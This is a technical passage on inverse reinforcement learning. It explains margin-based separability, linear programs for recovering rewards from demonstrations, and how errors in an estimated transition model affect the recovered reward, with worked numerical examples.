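*Towards A Deeper Geometric, Analytic and Algorithmic Understanding of Margins* (2014) deals with the same difficulty for margins in general. It replaces the classical margin with an "affine-margin", which considers only directions within the span of the data, and finds that the affine-margin determines how fast iterative algorithms converge.

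### β-strict separability

The margin of a reward is its smallest product with any constraint vector, after scaling the reward so that its absolute values sum to 1. Without the scaling the margin would mean nothing, since doubling the reward doubles every product. Komanduru and Honorio call a problem β-strictly separable if some reward R* satisfies

Σ |R*(s)| = 1 and F(a,i)·R* ≥ β > 0 for every state i and every other action a.

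A problem has this property for some β exactly when it is in regime 3. A constant reward can't satisfy the definition, because its products are all zero, so the correction to the regimes doesn't affect the definition. A problem that is separable for one β is also separable for any smaller one, so from here on β means the largest possible value.

This β depends on the environment and the demonstrated policy. It measures how well the most favourable reward separates a1 from the alternatives, but the demonstrator may have had a different reward. In the earlier three-state example, where the only constraint vector is (0.3, −0.1, −0.2), the reward (1, 0, 0) achieves the largest margin, 0.3. A demonstrator whose reward is (1, 2, 0) also always takes a1, but that reward has a margin of only 0.1/3, or about 0.03.

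Komanduru and Honorio assume that no constraint vector is zero. This excludes alternatives with exactly the same effect as the demonstrated action, which are common. In a grid where moving into a wall leaves the agent in place, for example, an expert can stay in a corner by walking into either wall. The alternative action then has a zero constraint vector, which puts the origin in the hull and makes the margin zero. Removing the duplicate action from that state fixes this, and is safe because the product of a zero vector with any reward is zero. But a learner with an estimated model may fail to detect the duplicate, because estimation error makes the two actions' transition rows slightly different. Their difference, which is entirely noise, then becomes a constraint on the reward.

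### Why a zero margin is unstable

In regimes 1 and 3, a sufficiently small error in the transition model moves the hull without changing the regime. In regime 2, the origin is on the hull's boundary, so an arbitrarily small shift of the hull can put the origin outside it or in its interior.

This happens in a modified version of the three-state example. In the original, a1 leads to the states with probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) from every state, and a2 with probabilities (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). In the modified version, a2 leads to them with probabilities (0.75, 0.25, 0) from state 2. The constraint vector for state 2 is then (−0.15, 0.05, 0.1), which points opposite to the vector (0.3, −0.1, −0.2) for states 1 and 3, so a fitting reward must have a product of zero with both. Up to an added constant, the only such rewards are multiples of (1, 3, 0), and under all of them the two actions tie in every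 state.

Now suppose the learner knows everything exactly except a2's probabilities in states 1 and 3.

- If it estimates (0.3, 0.39, 0.31) for both states, the problem appears to be in regime 3. The reward (1, 3.1, 0) fits strictly, and state 2 looks like the best state.
- If it estimates (0.3, 0.41, 0.29) for both, the problem again appears to be in regime 3. But now (−1, −2.9, 0) fits strictly, and state 2 looks like the worst state.
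- If it makes one error in state 1 and the other in state 3, the origin falls inside the hull. Only constant rewards fit, and the expert's behaviour seems inexplicable.

No entry is wrong by more than 0.01, and errors a hundred times smaller would have the same three effects. This is why Komanduru and Honorio say that a regime 2 problem would take infinitely many samples to solve. Finite data almost always leave some error, and here the direction of that error determines the answer.

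The errors that push the problem into regime 3 are more dangerous because they are harder to detect. Failing to find a fitting reward is a sign that something is wrong, but in regime 3 the learner finds a strictly fitting reward and gets no such sign unless it also checks the margin.

### The linear program and its dual

Komanduru and Honorio propose the following program:

minimise Σ |R(s)| subject to F(a,i)·R ≥ 1 for every state i and every other action a.

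The 1 on the right rules out the zero reward and otherwise only fixes the scale, since any reward with strictly positive products can be multiplied by a constant until every product is at least 1. Splitting R into a positive part u and a negative part w, both non-negative, with R = u − w, and minimising the sum of all their entries puts the program in standard linear form, with 2n variables and n(k − 1) constraints.

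The minimum is 1/β. If a reward with absolute values summing to 1 has margin β, dividing it by β gives products of at least 1 and a sum of 1/β, so the minimum is at most 1/β. Conversely, if a reward satisfies the constraints and its absolute values sum to M, dividing it by M gives a normalised reward with a margin of at least 1/M. Since no normalised reward has a margin above β, M is at least 1/β.

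In the two-state example, the constraints are 0.4(R(1) − R(2)) ≥ 1 and 0.1(R(1) − R(2)) ≥ 1. The second requires R(1) − R(2) ≥ 10, which makes the first redundant. The smallest possible sum of the rewards' absolute values is therefore 10, so β = 0.1.

The rewards (10, 0), (5, −5) and (0, −10) all reach this minimum. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change any product, so the program uses a constant that minimises the sum of absolute values, which puts the median reward at zero. With an odd number of states, at least one state must have a reward of exactly zero. Komanduru and Honorio value this kind of objective because it favours rewards with few nonzero entries, but such a zero can be a side effect of the normalisation and isn't evidence that the demonstrator is indifferent to the state.

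The dual program gives β a geometric meaning. Assign a weight y(a,i) ≥ 0 to each constraint, and

maximise Σ y(a,i) subject to every entry of Σ y(a,i) F(a,i) lying between −1 and 1.

Let t be the sum of the weights and write y = tq, so that the weights q sum to 1. Then Σ q(a,i) F(a,i) is a point in the convex hull, and the constraint limits t to 1 divided by that point's largest absolute entry. To make t as large as possible, choose the point of the hull whose largest absolute entry is smallest. By linear programming duality, the two programs have the same optimal value, so

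β = the smallest value of max |x(s)| among all points x in the convex hull.

β is the distance from the origin to the hull, measured by the largest absolute entry. In the two-state example, the hull is the segment from (0.1, −0.1) to (0.4, −0.4), so β = 0.1.

One half of this result follows without a duality theorem. For any normalised reward R and any point x in the hull, the smallest product F(a,i)·R is at most the weighted average x·R, which is at most the largest absolute entry of x. Any point in the hull therefore gives an upper bound on β, and any normalised reward gives a lower bound. If a solver reports a point and a reward whose bounds are equal, anyone can verify the margin with a few multiplications.

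The same relationship is standard for support vector machines, which are classifiers that place a plane as far as possible from the data on either side. *Fast Margin Maximization via Dual Acceleration* (2021) proves it for Euclidean distance, where the largest margin equals the length of the shortest vector in the hull. If the reward is measured with a different norm, the distance must be measured with that norm's dual, a pairing that *On ℓp-Support Vector Machines and Multidimensional Kernels* (2017) attributes to Mangasarian. When the reward is measured by the sum of its absolute values, the dual norm is the largest absolute entry, which is also a natural measure of the error in a constraint vector.

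The dual weights also show which choices limit the margin. A constraint can have positive weight only if its product is exactly 1 at the optimum. In the two-state example, all the weight is on a2 in state 2, so improving the separation in state 1 wouldn't raise β.

If the program has no solution, the margin is zero. This follows from an argument that *Sharp margin-based generalization bounds for realizable SVM* (2026) uses for classifiers: a reward whose products are all at least 1 also has a product of at least 1 with every point in the hull, so the hull can't contain the origin. Conversely, if the origin is outside the hull, the point in the hull nearest to it in Euclidean distance is a reward with strictly positive products.

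A second linear program distinguishes regimes 1 and 2. It finds weights q(a,i) that sum to 1 and make Σ q(a,i) F(a,i) zero, with the smallest weight as large as possible. The problem is in regime 1 if this smallest weight is positive and the constraint vectors have rank n − 1. Otherwise it is in regime 2, and some non-constant reward fits with ties.

A learner that doesn't know the true transition probabilities has to build the program from P̂, so the program's minimum gives the margin of the estimated problem. The minimum is 300 for either misleading regime 3 estimate in the unstable example, compared with 3.3 for the original three-state example. A very large minimum is a warning that the fit may depend on errors in the model.

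### Ng and Russell's program

The program that Ng and Russell proposed in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* also looks for a reward that separates a1 from the alternatives, but it adds up the separation across states:

maximise Σ min F(a,i)·R − λ Σ |R(s)| subject to F(a,i)·R ≥ 0 and |R(s)| ≤ R_max.

The first sum is over states, and each term is the minimum over the alternatives in that state. The parameter λ penalizes large rewards and is unrelated to the entropy weight of a soft-optimal expert.

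Because this program maximises a total, it can return a reward that gives no separation in one state if the gain elsewhere is larger. This happens in the three-state example if a2 instead leads from state 2 to the three states with probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The constraint vector for state 2 is then (−0.2, 0.2, 0), and the other two are still (0.3, −0.1, −0.2). With R_max = 1 and λ below 0.2, Ng and Russell's program returns (1, 1, −1). The products are 0.4 in states 1 and 3 but zero in state 2, where the two actions tie. With λ between 0.2 and 0.4, the program returns (0, 0, −1), which also gives a tie in state 2, and above 0.4 it returns zero everywhere.

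Yet the problem is strictly separable. The program of Komanduru and Honorio returns the reward (0, 5, −7.5), which gives a product of 1 in every state. Its absolute values sum to 12.5, so β = 0.08. Suppose these transition probabilities were estimates and a2 actually leads from state 2 to the three states with probabilities (0.8, 0.11, 0.09). The true product in state 2 is then −0.02 under the reward (1, 1, −1), so a2 is better than the demonstrated action a1. Under (0, 5, −7.5) it is 0.875, and a1 remains optimal.

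The two programs also fail differently. If only constant rewards fit, the constraints F(a,i)·R ≥ 1 have no solution and the solver reports this, whereas Ng and Russell's program returns zero. Their program can also return zero when a good reward exists, if the penalty λ is too high. Zhu and colleagues derive a value of λ above which zero is always optimal, and suggest searching for a λ just below it to obtain the simplest reward. In the two-state example this threshold is 0.5. The answer is (R_max, −R_max) below it and (0, 0) above it, so λ determines only whether the answer is zero. The bound R_max affects the scale of the answer but not which states have nonzero rewards.

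Zhu and colleagues tested Ng and Russell's program on a 16-by-16 grid with five actions, in which the agent makes a random move 10 per cent of the time. Given the optimal policy, the program took 1.65 seconds to recover a reward whose cosine similarity with the true one was 0.85 (1 would mean the same direction). The optimal policy computed from this reward matched the original in 94 per cent of states. The constraints guarantee that the original policy is optimal under the recovered reward, so the mismatches must be ties, which the other program excludes, apart from numerical error. Zhu and colleagues publish short code, which can be adapted to the other program by requiring products of at least 1, minimising only the sum of absolute rewards, and removing the bound R_max.

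They also deal with experts whose goal changes over time, such as an agent that chases one reward after another around a grid. There may be no single reward that explains such behaviour, so they split the recording wherever the goal changes and impose the constraints only on the states visited in each part. They restrict the transition matrices to the visited states and rescale the rows to sum to 1, which deliberately introduces transition error. They expect this to cause only some approximation error in many cases, but they don't bound it.

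### What makes a margin small

If two actions have nearly equal effects in even one state, the margin of the whole problem is small under every reward. Each constraint vector belongs to the hull, so β can't exceed the largest absolute entry of any of them. That entry is at most the sum of the absolute differences between the two transition rows being compared, divided by 2(1 − γ). If a2 in the two-state example led from state 2 to state 1 with probability 0.89 instead of 0.8, β would fall from 0.1 to 0.01, even though state 1 would be unchanged.

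Later steps can partly cancel a difference between two actions. Suppose one action leads to state 1 and the other to state 2, and a1 then always switches between the two states. The agent's visits alternate, which shrinks the difference by a factor of 1 + γ. The total can't shrink by more than this factor, because the absolute entries of F(a,i) always sum to at least the total row difference divided by 1 + γ. But the largest entry can still be small if the sum is spread over many states.

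Margins can also be small because choices in different states constrain the reward in nearly opposite directions. In the example with β = 0.08, the largest entries of the constraint vectors are 0.3 and 0.2, so each choice alone would allow a much larger margin. The choice in state 2 requires a higher reward in state 2 than in state 1, while the choices in the other two states favour a higher reward in state 1, so a reward can satisfy both only by a small margin.

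If the intended reward makes two actions almost equally good in the demonstrator's view, its margin is small even when β is large. The program will then tend to find a different reward with a bigger margin. For the demonstrator whose intended reward is (1, 2, 0) in the original three-state example, the program returns (3.33, 0, 0), which ranks state 1 above state 2.

β depends on the number of states because they share a fixed total of reward. In a model made of m copies of the two-state example, with no transitions between copies, each copy needs a difference of 10 between its two rewards. The minimum is therefore 10m, and β is 0.1/m. With ten copies, β is 0.01, even though the actions in each copy differ as much as they do in the original example.

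Komanduru and Honorio find a steeper decline in the family of problems they built for their 2021 lower bound, where a1 leads to all n states with equal probability. They arrange the row differences around each reward using evenly spread points on a sphere. If the length of the row differences and the angle between neighbouring points stay fixed, the margin their formula guarantees falls roughly as n^(−3/2). Even small problems can have narrow margins. The random problems they used to test their program had 5 to 10 states and a β of about 0.0032.

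## How much transition error a margin tolerates

A learner that has only an estimated model P̂ solves the linear program with estimated constraint vectors F̂(a,i). The program returns a reward R̂ that satisfies F̂(a,i)·R̂ ≥ 1 for all of these vectors, but the demonstrated policy is optimal for R̂ under the true dynamics only if the true vectors satisfy F(a,i)·R̂ ≥ 0. Whether they do depends on how far F̂ is from F compared with the margin β, and that distance depends on the errors in P̂.

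### The β/2 rule

Suppose no entry of any F̂(a,i) differs from the true entry by more than ε. Komanduru and Honorio prove that if

ε ≤ β(1 − c)/(2 − c)

for some c between 0 and 1, then F(a,i)·R̂ ≥ c for every state and every alternative. The learner's own products are all at least 1, so c is the share of this separation that is certain to survive under the true model.

The proof first compares the two models' products for the same reward. F(a,i)·R̂ equals F̂(a,i)·R̂ plus (F(a,i) − F̂(a,i))·R̂. The first part is at least 1 because R̂ satisfies the learner's constraints. The second part multiplies each state's reward by an error of at most ε, so it can't be lower than −ε Σ |R̂(s)|. Therefore

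F(a,i)·R̂ ≥ 1 − ε Σ |R̂(s)|.

Large rewards magnify the errors, so the program's objective, which keeps the sum of absolute rewards small, also protects against them.

Let R* be the reward with margin β, whose absolute values sum to 1. By the same comparison, the products for R* under the estimated model are at least β − ε. If ε < β, dividing R* by β − ε gives a reward that satisfies all the learner's constraints and whose absolute values sum to 1/(β − ε). R̂ has the smallest sum of absolute values among rewards that satisfy these constraints, so Σ |R̂(s)| ≤ 1/(β − ε).

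Putting the two inequalities together gives

F(a,i)·R̂ ≥ 1 − ε/(β − ε) = (β − 2ε)/(β − ε),

and the right-hand side is at least c exactly when ε(2 − c) ≤ β(1 − c), which is the condition of the theorem.

With c = 0 the condition is ε ≤ β/2. The demonstrated action is strictly better everywhere when ε is below β/2, but the guarantee allows ties at exactly β/2. Keeping half of the separation requires ε ≤ β/3, and keeping 90 per cent requires ε ≤ β/11. The same two inequalities show that R̂, rescaled so that its absolute values sum to 1, has a true margin of at least β − 2ε. The error ε is subtracted twice because it can make the best reward look worse than it is and another reward look better.

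The 1/2 can't be improved in general. In a four-state example, a1 leads to the states with probabilities (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) from everywhere, and a2 with probabilities (0.2, 0.22, 0.29, 0.29). Every constraint vector is then (0.2, −0.02, −0.09, −0.09), so β = 0.2. A learner that knows a1 exactly but estimates a2 as (0.32, 0.1, 0.29, 0.29) computes (0.08, 0.1, −0.09, −0.09), and its program returns the reward (0, 10, 0, 0). The product of this reward and the true constraint vector is −0.2, so a2 is actually better than the demonstrated action under this reward. Here ε is 0.12, a little above β/2 = 0.1. Moving the true vector's entry for state 2 closer to zero brings the smallest harmful error arbitrarily close to 0.1.

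The theorem guarantees a feasible reward, but not necessarily the intended one. In the original three-state example, the intended reward (1, 2, 0) has a margin of about 0.03 and fits the estimated model as long as ε is no larger than that margin. But even with ε = 0, the program returns a different reward with a larger margin. Keeping the intended reward among the candidates requires estimating the whole feasible set. The theorem also assumes that the learner knows the demonstrated action in every state.

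*Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (Dexter, Bello and Honorio, 2021) extends the rule to states that fill an interval, such as positions along a track. A linear program can't impose a constraint at every point, so the paper imposes constraints on a grid that has a point within distance h of every state. If the products of a normalised reward change by at most ρ per unit of distance, a product between grid points can be up to hρ lower than at the nearest grid point. The rule becomes ε ≤ (β − hρ)/2, where ε now bounds row sums of errors instead of single entries. A coarser grid therefore leaves less of the margin for transition error.

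### From transition probabilities to constraint vectors

A learner usually knows something about the accuracy of P̂, but not of F̂. Let η be the largest error in any single entry of P̂. Komanduru and Honorio show that

ε ≤ 2η((n − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)².

Their argument follows the error through the series I + γP_a1 + γ²P_a1² + …, whose terms contain the transition probabilities over j steps. Leaving out the subscript a1, one can split the error in these as

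P̂^j − P^j = P̂(P̂^(j−1) − P^(j−1)) + (P̂ − P)P^(j−1).

The first part averages the errors over j − 1 steps, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The second part sums n errors, each at most η and with weight at most 1, so it can't exceed nη. The error is therefore at most η after one step and grows by at most nη with each further step. For each j, the errors in a1 and in the alternative together contribute at most 2(jn + 1)η, and summing these contributions with weights γ^j gives the bound.

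With two states and γ = 0.5, the factor is 12. In one set of Komanduru and Honorio's test problems, with five states, γ = 0.1 and β of about 0.0032, it is about 3.5. To satisfy the β/2 rule by this route in those problems, the learner would have to know every transition probability to within about 0.0005.

The published version of the paper replaces n with d, the largest number of nonzero entries in any row of the transition matrices, which greatly reduces the factor when each state has few possible successors. For a grid of 100 cells with at most five successors each and γ = 0.9, the factor drops from about 18,000 to 920. But Komanduru and Honorio assume maximum likelihood estimates, which give zero probability to transitions that never happen. A simulator or a smoothed estimate may give many impossible transitions a small probability. Only nonzero probabilities can be underestimated, so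 each row has at most d underestimates. Since the errors in a row sum to zero, the absolute errors sum to at most 2dη. Replacing d with 2d therefore makes the bound valid for these estimates too, and raises the grid's factor to 1,820.

### A bound without the number of states

The errors in a row can't all have the same sign, because the rows of P and P̂ both sum to 1. The argument with n doesn't use this fact, but the following derivation, which goes beyond Komanduru and Honorio's proof, does. It measures transition error by Δ, the largest sum of absolute errors in any row.

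For a reward R, let V = (I − γP_a1)^(-1) R be the value function when the agent always takes a1, and let span(V) be the largest entry of V minus the smallest. Then F(a,i)·R = (P_a1(i) − P_a(i))V. Replacing P with P̂ changes both the transition rows and V.

To bound the effect of the row errors, let x be any vector whose entries sum to zero. The product xV is the effect of moving a total weight of ½ Σ |x(s)| from some states to others, and each unit moved changes the result by at most span(V). So |xV| ≤ ½ Σ |x(s)| span(V). The errors in the rows for a1 and a each contribute at most ½Δ span(V), so together they contribute at most Δ span(V).

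For the value function, let V̂ be the value function of the same reward under P̂. Subtracting the two Bellman equations gives

V̂ − V = γP̂_a1(V̂ − V) + γ(P̂_a1 − P_a1)V.

Each entry of the last term is at most ½γΔ span(V) in absolute value, so the term's span is at most γΔ span(V). Averaging with P̂_a1 can't increase a span, so span(V̂ − V) ≤ γ span(V̂ − V) + γΔ span(V), which rearranges to span(V̂ − V) ≤ γΔ span(V)/(1 − γ). The difference between two estimated rows moves a total probability of at most 1, so its product with the value function changes by at most span(V̂ − V) when V̂ replaces V.

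Adding the two contributions gives

|F̂(a,i)·R − F(a,i)·R| ≤ Δ span(V) (1 + γ/(1 − γ)) = Δ span(V)/(1 − γ).

The two-state example, where γ = 0.5 and a1 leads to state 1 with probability 0.9 from both states, provides a numerical check of the bound. The reward (10, 0) has a value function with span 10 and a product of 1 in state 2. Suppose the learner estimates this probability as 0.88 instead of 0.9 for a1, and as 0.82 instead of 0.8 for a2 in state 2. The product falls to 0.6, a change of 0.4, which is within the bound of 0.8 for Δ = 0.04. The published factor of 12 would raise the bound to 2.4.

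In other environments the bound is almost exact, so the factor 1/(1 − γ) is necessary. Suppose there are two states, a1 always stays in the current state, a2 always moves to the other, γ = 0.9 and the reward is (1, 0). The value function has span 10. If the learner believes that each action has the other's effect with probability 0.001, then Δ = 0.002 and the product in state 1 changes by 0.1965, while the bound is 0.2.

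Applying the bound to a reward of 1 in a single state and 0 elsewhere gives the error in one entry of F̂(a,i). Such a reward has a value function with a span of at most 1/(1 − γ), so

ε ≤ Δ/(1 − γ)².

This agrees with a result of Dexter and colleagues for coefficient matrices that represent continuous dynamics. If the absolute values in each row of these matrices sum to at most B, and the absolute errors in each row sum to at most Δ, then the absolute errors in each row of F̂ sum to at most 2Δ/(1 − γB)². For ordinary transition matrices B is 1, and the same argument gives 2Δ/(1 − γ)². Since the errors in a constraint vector sum to zero, no single error can exceed half of this, Δ/(1 − γ)².

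The bound requires γB < 1, which always holds for transition matrices but not for coefficient matrices. In one experiment, γ was 0.7 and B was 1.45, so γB was 1.015 and the bound didn't apply. The algorithm's failure rate still fell with more data as the theory predicts, which suggests that the condition is stricter than necessary.

The new bound can still depend on the number of states, n, because Δ may be as large as nη if every entry is wrong by η. In Komanduru and Honorio's five-state problems, the published factor of 3.5 is better than the 4.9 that Δ/(1 − γ)² gives in the worst case. The new bound helps most when γ is close to 1, when the errors affect few entries, or when the value function has a small span. In the original three-state example, γ is 0.9, but a1 has the same effect from every state, so the value function for the program's reward, (3.33, 0, 0), has a span of only 3.33.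 The reward's product of 1 stays non-negative if Δ is at most 0.03, which allows an error of 0.015 in every entry. The published factor is 560 in this example and allows an error of about 0.0005 for the same reward.

*Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also has the number of states, n, in its bound. It shows that for every reward feasible under the true model, some reward feasible under the estimated model lies within γ n τ R_max/(1 − γ) of it, where R_max limits the size of the rewards and τ is half of Δ. The factor n appears because the proof sums τ over next states, although τ already contains that sum. Because the errors sum to zero, n can be replaced with 2. The paper's stated assumption limits only the average error over visited states, but bounding the largest reward difference requires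 a limit on the error in the worst state. The result also shows only that a nearby feasible reward exists, and a particular program may return a different one.

### Tolerances in the two-state example

The true margin in the two-state example is 0.1, so the β/2 rule requires ε ≤ 0.05. A learner that wants to know only whether the reward (10, 0) keeps non-negative products can use the whole margin and allow ε up to 0.1. Combining each requirement with each bound gives these tolerances for a single entry of P̂:

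| Requirement | Published factor | Span bound |
|---|---|---|
| β/2 rule, for whatever reward the program returns | 0.004 | 0.0125 |
| Non-negative products for the reward (10, 0) | 0.008 | 0.025 |

The exact tolerance is 0.05. With two states, only the ranking of their rewards matters, and the closest comparison is in state 2, where a1 leads to state 1 with probability 0.9 and a2 with probability 0.8. If both estimates are wrong by less than 0.05, a1 still appears more likely to lead to state 1. Because only the ranking matters, checking the reward (10, 0) is enough. If it still fits strictly, the program must return a reward that ranks the states correctly.

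The published route's tolerance of 0.004 is therefore about twelve times stricter than this problem requires, and the span bound's tolerance of 0.025 for (10, 0) is twice as strict as required. Most of this factor of two comes from assuming that the estimated rows for a1 and a2 might have nothing in common. In state 2 they are almost the same, and using the actual distance between them raises the tolerance to about 0.042.

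Suppose the errors slightly exceed 0.05, and the learner estimates 0.84 for a1 and 0.86 for a2 in state 2. The expert's choice in state 2 now seems to require a higher reward in state 2 than in state 1, while the choice in state 1 still requires the opposite. No reward function strictly satisfies both requirements, so the program has no solution.

Errors must exceed 0.2 to reverse the comparison in state 1 as well. If the learner estimates 0.69 for a1 from both states, and 0.71 and 0.9 for a2 from states 1 and 2, both choices seem to require a higher reward in state 2. The program returns (0, 50), for which the true products are −20 and −5. An agent that optimises this reward in the real environment will do the opposite of the demonstrator in both states.

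The large minimum of 50 in that case suggests that something is wrong, but a reward can be reversed without such a large minimum. If a programming error swaps the two action labels in the model, the program returns a reward of about (0, 11.5). Its minimum is close to the true problem's 10, so the estimated problem looks almost as well separated as the real one, even though the reward is backwards.

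### Checking a solution when β is unknown

In practice the learner doesn't know β, because computing it requires the true model. It can still use the first inequality of the proof, F(a,i)·R̂ ≥ 1 − ε Σ |R̂(s)|, which doesn't contain β. The demonstrated policy is optimal for R̂ under the true dynamics if

Σ |R̂(s)| ≤ 1/ε.

Komanduru and Honorio require a sum much smaller than 1/ε, but a sum of at most 1/ε is enough for optimality, and a sum less than 1/ε is enough for strict optimality. The margin of the estimated problem is 1 divided by the sum, so the condition for optimality is that the estimated margin is at least as large as ε, the error in the constraint vectors.

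Whenever ε ≤ β/2, the solution passes the check, because its sum is at most 1/(β − ε), which is then at most 1/ε. A solution can also pass when ε > β/2, since the check tests only the reward that the program returned. In the four-state example, the misleading reward correctly fails because its sum is 10 and 1/ε is about 8.3, but failing the check doesn't prove that a reward is wrong.

The span bound gives a second check. Nothing in its derivation depends on which of the two models is the true one, so the learner can use V̂, the value function of R̂ under its own model. Each true product is at least

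F̂(a,i)·R̂ − Δ span(V̂)/(1 − γ).

If span(V̂) ≤ (1 − γ)/Δ, every product is non-negative. The learner can also apply the formula to each choice separately to see where accuracy matters most. If the estimated model matches the two-state example, the reward (10, 0) gives products of 4 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. The guarantee then holds up to Δ = 0.2 for state 1, but only up to Δ = 0.05 for state 2.

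Both checks depend on an accurate value for the error ε. Sampling theory can supply one for a model estimated from real transitions, but it can't detect a biased simulator. If the user of the model with swapped labels believes that ε is 0.01, the reversed reward passes, because the sum of 11.5 is far below 1/ε = 100. It would fail with the true ε, which is about 0.75.

### When the program has no solution

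The second step of the proof shows that the program has a solution if ε < β. An infeasible program therefore shows only that β ≤ ε, meaning that the margin of the true problem is no larger than the error in the constraint vectors. The margin might be positive but too small to detect with such an inaccurate model, as in the two-state example with one reversed comparison, or it might be zero.

A more accurate model helps distinguish these cases. If the program remains infeasible as ε shrinks, the upper limit on β shrinks too, and an explanation other than transition error becomes more likely. The demonstrator may have made a mistake or acted on false beliefs about the dynamics. The reward may depend on the action, for instance because one action takes more effort. Or two actions may have identical effects. A perfect transition model would solve only this last problem.

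The solver can show which choices conflict. When the program is infeasible, some weighted average of the estimated constraint vectors is zero, and at most n of them need positive weight. No reward can make all the choices with positive weight strictly optimal under P̂. In the two-state example with one reversed comparison, the choice in state 2 gets about 95 per cent of the weight because its constraint vector is much shorter than the one for state 1. A small error can reverse a short vector, so the transition probabilities used to compute it are a sensible place to start collecting more data. The weights don't show which choice the model has wrong, or whether the demonstrator made the error instead.

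Komanduru and Honorio use hard constraints, but relaxing them would let the program always return a reward. Support vector machines often relax constraints with a "soft margin", which permits violations but penalizes them. If the program allows the product for one choice to fall to 1 − ξ, the first inequality guarantees only F(a,i)·R̂ ≥ 1 − ξ − ε Σ |R̂(s)| for that choice. Choices whose constraints are fully met can still pass the check, but a choice with ξ above 1 already contradicts the returned reward under the learner's own model.

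## Estimating every compatible reward instead of one

A learner can estimate the whole set of feasible rewards and choose from it later, for example after seeing the demonstrator in a second environment. If it computes only one feasible reward, that reward may not be the intended one. Metelli, Ramponi, Concetti and Restelli proposed estimating the whole set in 2021. In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli worked out how far the estimated set can be from the true set when the transition model is wrong.

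### The form of a feasible reward

If the reward may depend on both the state and the action, every feasible reward for an exactly optimal expert has the form derived earlier,

r(s,a) = v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) − h(s,a),

where h is zero for the actions the expert takes and non-negative for the others. The converse also holds. Pick any function v and any such h, and the formula gives a reward under which the expert's value function is v and Q(s,a) = v(s) − h(s,a). No action has a higher Q-value than the expert's, so the reward is feasible.

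A learner can therefore generate members of the set by choosing v and h, without solving any inequalities. The transition model appears only in the middle term, so the effect of an error in the model is easy to trace.

### What a wrong model does to a reward

Keep v and h fixed and replace P with P̂. The formula now gives a reward r̂ that is feasible under P̂, and subtracting the two versions leaves

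r̂(s,a) − r(s,a) = γ Σ (P(s′|s,a) − P̂(s′|s,a)) v(s′).

So the reward changes by the discounted difference between the two models' predicted values for the next state. The Q-values are v(s) − h(s,a) under both models, so the gap in Q-value between each action and the expert's stays the same.

In the three-state example, a learner that estimated a2's probabilities as (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) instead of (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) wrongly rejected the reward (1, 2, 0). Subtracting 1 everywhere gives the equivalent reward (0, 1, −1), which lies between −1 and 1. Its value function is (1.8, 2.8, 0.8) for γ = 0.9. The formula leaves the reward for a1 unchanged and lowers the reward for a2 by 0.9 × 0.1 × (2.8 − 0.8) = 0.18 in every state. The learner still can't accept (0, 1, −1), but it can accept a reward within 0.18 of it, in which a slightly lower reward for a2 offsets the error in the model.

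The change is at most ½γΔ span(v), where Δ is again the largest sum of absolute errors in any row, and the example reaches this limit. If no reward exceeds R_max in absolute value, the limit is at most γΔR_max/(1 − γ), which is the corrected form of Zhan and colleagues' bound.

If rewards are unbounded, the change can be arbitrarily large. Multiplying the reward by 1,000, for example, turns a change of 0.18 into one of 180. Any positive multiple of a feasible reward is also feasible, so if a feasible reward is some distance from the other model's set, scaling it up moves it arbitrarily far from that set. Two unbounded feasible sets are therefore either identical or infinitely far apart.

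### The Lipschitz theorem

Metelli and colleagues study undiscounted tasks of H steps with rewards between −1 and 1. The reward, the transition probabilities and the policy may all change from step to step. The formula for a feasible reward stays the same, except that v and h also depend on the step and γ is 1. At step t, H − t + 1 steps remain, so v can't exceed H − t + 1 in absolute value.

They measure the distance between two feasible sets by the Hausdorff distance. This is the largest distance from any reward in either set to the closest reward in the other, where the distance between two rewards is their largest difference in any single entry. If the Hausdorff distance is at most d, the estimated set contains a reward within d of the intended one, and any reward the learner picks from the estimated set is within d of a truly feasible one. The 2021 paper used a less demanding criterion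 that checks only one reference reward from each set.

The 2021 analysis overlooked that the changed reward may fall outside the permitted range, and so outside the estimated set. In the example, the reward for a2 in state 3 falls from −1 to −1.18. In an extreme example from the 2023 paper, with ten steps and a badly wrong model, a reward of 0 becomes −9. Dividing the whole changed reward by 1 + e, where e is the largest change in any entry, brings it back into range. The expert stays optimal because the divisor is positive, and the result is at most 2e/(1 + e) from the original reward. In the example with e = 0.18, the distance equals this bound, 0.305.

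The theorem follows by bounding e. For each state, action and step t, start with the sum of absolute errors in the transition row. Add 1 if the true and estimated policies disagree about whether the expert ever takes the action there, and multiply the total by H − t + 1. If ρ is the largest number this produces, then

Hausdorff distance ≤ 2ρ/(1 + ρ) ≤ 2ρ.

A bound proportional to the error is called a Lipschitz bound. When the learner knows the policy, ρ is at most HΔ. In a ten-step task, the sets stay within 0.1 of each other when the error in Δ is 0.0053.

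The bound is informative only when ρ is below 1. The zero reward belongs to every feasible set, and every permitted reward is within 1 of it, so the Hausdorff distance can't exceed 1 anyway. A single disagreement about whether the expert ever takes an action makes ρ at least 1.

A learner that doesn't know the expert's policy can accept wrong rewards if it never sees one of the expert's rare actions. Suppose a one-step task has one state and two actions, and the expert takes a2 once in a million times. An exactly optimal expert takes only optimal actions, so the two actions must have equal rewards. A learner that has seen only a1 also accepts a reward of 1 for a1 and −1 for a2. The closest feasible reward is 0 for both actions, so the learner's reward is off by 1 on each. An action's frequency matters only because it affects whether the learner sees the action. Metelli and colleagues therefore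 assume, when the policy is unknown, that the expert takes each of its actions with at least some known probability, and they prove that the number of observations needed grows without limit as this probability approaches zero.

When the sets are close, the loss from using the right candidate is also limited. If a reward is within d of the intended one, an agent that optimises it in the original environment loses at most 2Hd under the intended reward. But the estimated set doesn't show which candidate is that close. Metelli and colleagues leave open how a guarantee for the whole set carries over to a single reward chosen by a rule such as maximum margin.

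### Three restrictions that break the guarantee

The Lipschitz theorem depends on the reward being adjustable to offset model error, as with the small penalty on a2 above. Metelli and colleagues give three common restrictions that prevent this adjustment. Under each, two models can be arbitrarily close while their feasible sets stay a constant distance apart.

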